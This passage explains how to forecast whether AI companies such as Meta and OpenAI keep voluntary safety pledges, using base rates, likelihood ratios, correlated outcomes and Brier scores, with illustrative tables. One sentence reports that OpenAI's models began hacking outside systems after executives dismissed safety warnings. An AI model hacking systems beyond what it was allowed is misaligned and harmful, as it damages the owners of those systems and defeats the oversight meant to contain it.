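The closest precedent is the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, which also had a deadline, required little of companies and was easy to check. On the most generous count, 12 of the 20 signatories (60 percent) kept it. The rates for other voluntary promises are similar or lower when silence counts as failure, as it does in this question. Companies reported meeting 61 percent of the emissions targets that ended in 2020, and 12 of the 27 signatories of the Munich accord on elections (44 percent) answered the last request for a progress report.

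At least five of the six companies that signed the White House accord have published safety frameworks, so the group's record on that one earlier promise is much better than 60 percent. But some companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and naming an auditor requires more openness than the accord does. The forecast starts from 60 percent and then tries other values.

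The forecaster next converts the base rate to odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 60 percent gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The forecaster then multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the company will keep its pledge than if it won't.

Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for a bad privacy record, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose 40 percent of companies that keep this kind of pledge have a record as bad as Meta's, compared with 50 percent of those that break it. The ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which means a bad record multiplies the odds of a broken pledge by 1.25. Kedia and colleagues found an effect of about this size in financial reporting, where a worse record of unrelated violations multiplied the odds of enforcement over false accounts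 by about 1.25.

The new odds are 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, and 1.2/2.2 is about 55 percent. Meta's record has lowered the forecast by about five percentage points.

Both inputs could be wrong, so the forecaster should check how much the forecast depends on them. In the table, a ratio of 0.5 means a record like Meta's is twice as common among companies that fail as among those that don't, and 0.25 means it is four times as common.

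| Base rate | No weight on the record (ratio 1) | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 14% |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 43% | 27% |
| 80% | 80% | 76% | 67% | 50% |

If the ratio is close to 0.8, the choice of base rate matters far more than the record. The record matters about as much only if it is very strong evidence. With a base rate of 60 percent, lowering Meta's chance of keeping this pledge to 10 percent requires a record like Meta's to be more than 13 times as common among companies that fail to keep such pledges as among those that keep them. Even a fivefold ratio, as large as the difference in risk among financial advisers, would give Meta a 23 percent chance.

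A forecaster who adds more evidence risks counting the same information twice. Meta also has a poor record on child safety, and multiplying by 0.8 again would lower the forecast to 49 percent. That is correct only if the second record adds new information. The same chief executive was in charge throughout, and if his priorities explain both records, counting the first already accounts for most of the second.

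The same method applies to favourable evidence. Meta published a safety framework in February 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord, so missing the accord's first deadline would be unusually embarrassing. If those facts are 1.5 times as likely for a company that will keep the pledge as for one that won't, they raise the forecast from 55 to 64 percent, above the base rate.

Evidence should also be relevant to the specific promise being forecast. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. Duball adds that, according to emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. That report would justify a much larger adjustment than any old privacy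 case to a forecast of whether OpenAI will keep a promise to test models carefully, but it has little bearing on whether the company can sign a contract with an auditor by December 31.

### Allowing for companies that fail together

The calculation for Meta so far ignores what happens at the other five companies. But all six agreed their deadlines with the same government task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Stan. If the task force checks who has hired an auditor, all six will be under pressure to comply. They could all let the deadline pass if the task force loses interest or Congress starts work on a law that would replace the accord.

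A forecaster can account for this by describing two situations and giving each a probability. In this example, the figures are again invented. There is a 70 percent chance that the White House follows up and a 30 percent chance that it doesn't. Each company's chance of a "yes" is 70 percent if the White House follows up and 20 percent if it doesn't. The overall forecast for Meta is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, which is still 55 percent.

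For simplicity, the next table uses the same chance of success for all six companies. The average number of successes is 3.3 in both columns, but extreme outcomes are much more likely when a shared cause affects all the companies.

| Outcome | If the companies were independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All six succeed | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| All six fail | 0.8% | 7.9% |

The bottom row matters to a legislator who accepts the accord in place of a law. If the companies were independent, relying on six of them would offer some protection, because at least one would almost certainly have an auditor. With a shared cause, the chance that none has an auditor is nearly ten times higher, even though each company is just as reliable on its own.

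The connection also means that news about one company should change the forecasts for the others. In this example, if OpenAI turned out to have no auditor, it would become more likely that the White House had not followed up, and Meta's chance would fall from 55 to 43 percent. If OpenAI named one, Meta's chance would rise to 65 percent. Either change is about twice the effect of Meta's own privacy record. If three other companies had failed, Meta's chance would be 25 percent.

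Questions about whether at least one company will fail need similar care, because forecasters who agree about each company can still give very different answers. One question in the LessWrong post is how likely it is that, if Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI has built a model that could give critical help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least one company with such a model will renege on its framework by the end of 2027. If all three had such a model and each had a 20 percent chance of reneging, the answer would be 49 percent if they acted independently but 20 percent if they always acted together.

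The forces that move companies together can also change. Investors are a growing influence on two of the six. Basu reports that on the day of the signing OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, while Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose catastrophic risks. Investors might press both companies to hire respected auditors if they worry about those risks, or to release models sooner if they worry about growth. Neither pressure would appear in the companies' records on earlier technologies, because both are new.

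### Scoring the forecast

A single result cannot show whether a forecast of 55 percent was good, since both outcomes were quite likely. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts over time, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

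| Forecast that Meta succeeds | Score if it does | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Someone who gives Meta a 10 percent chance because it can't be trusted will look brilliant if Meta fails. But if the true probability is 55 percent, forecasting 10 percent on many similar questions would give an average score of 0.45, where lower is better. Forecasting 90 percent would average 0.37, and forecasting 55 percent would average 0.25. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so exaggerating what a record shows worsens a forecaster's average score over time.

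Unlike rank correlation, which uses only the order of the companies, the score also measures how far each probability was from what happened. Someone might have used the 2025 index to estimate that Anthropic had a 90 percent chance of keeping its pause commitment intact, OpenAI 80 percent, Google DeepMind 70 percent and Meta 60 percent. These invented forecasts follow the index's order, but because all four companies weakened their commitments, they would have scored an average of 0.58, more than twice as bad as giving every company 50 percent. A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual companies, but thought competition would lead any company to weaken a promise to pause and gave each one 20 percent, would have scored 0.04.

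Public forecasts on these subjects are scarce, and there seem to be no open questions on whether the signatories will meet the accord's deadlines. Two older questions on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, come closest. The first, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), was whether three or more leading companies would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. The combined estimate of its 58 forecasters was 10 percent at one point. The second, a linked question, was whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause in all training runs above a certain size before 2026. The estimate for that was 2.5 percent.

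Both questions have closed, so these figures are historical, not current probabilities. The questions were also about whether companies would make a new commitment or announce a pause, not whether they would keep an existing promise. Still, forecasters evidently thought voluntary restraint was unlikely. If the answer to the first question was no, a forecast of 10 percent scored 0.01. A score that good is easy to get when most people expect the same answer, so a forecaster should be compared with others who answered the same questions.

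The same approach can test whether companies' records are useful. One forecaster gives every company the base rate of 60 percent, and another adjusts that rate for each company's record. If records matter, the second forecaster should have a lower average score, but a small effect takes a very long time to show. The table shows roughly how many independent pledges by companies with bad records are needed for the second forecaster's expected advantage to be twice the usual random variation.

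| True likelihood ratio for a bad record | Correct forecast | Pledges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55% | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 130 |
| 0.25 | 27% | 30 |

AI companies will not make 1,300 comparable pledges in the near future, so if privacy records have only the modest effect that research on other industries suggests, nobody will be able to confirm it from AI companies' conduct. Forecasters will have to keep using estimates from other industries. If the effect were so large that a bad record made a breach nearly certain, it would be detectable much sooner.

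The accord's December timetable is a starting point for testing the record. It sets five dated commitments for each of six companies, which gives 30 outcomes by the end of January 2027. These provide much less evidence than 30 independent tests would, because only some of the companies have bad records and one decision in Washington could settle most of the outcomes at once.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are among the companies that have agreed to a new set of pledges, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The principles include "a human-centred approach" to developing AI. Nobody can score companies on that pledge until someone defines what would count as failing to meet it and sets a deadline.
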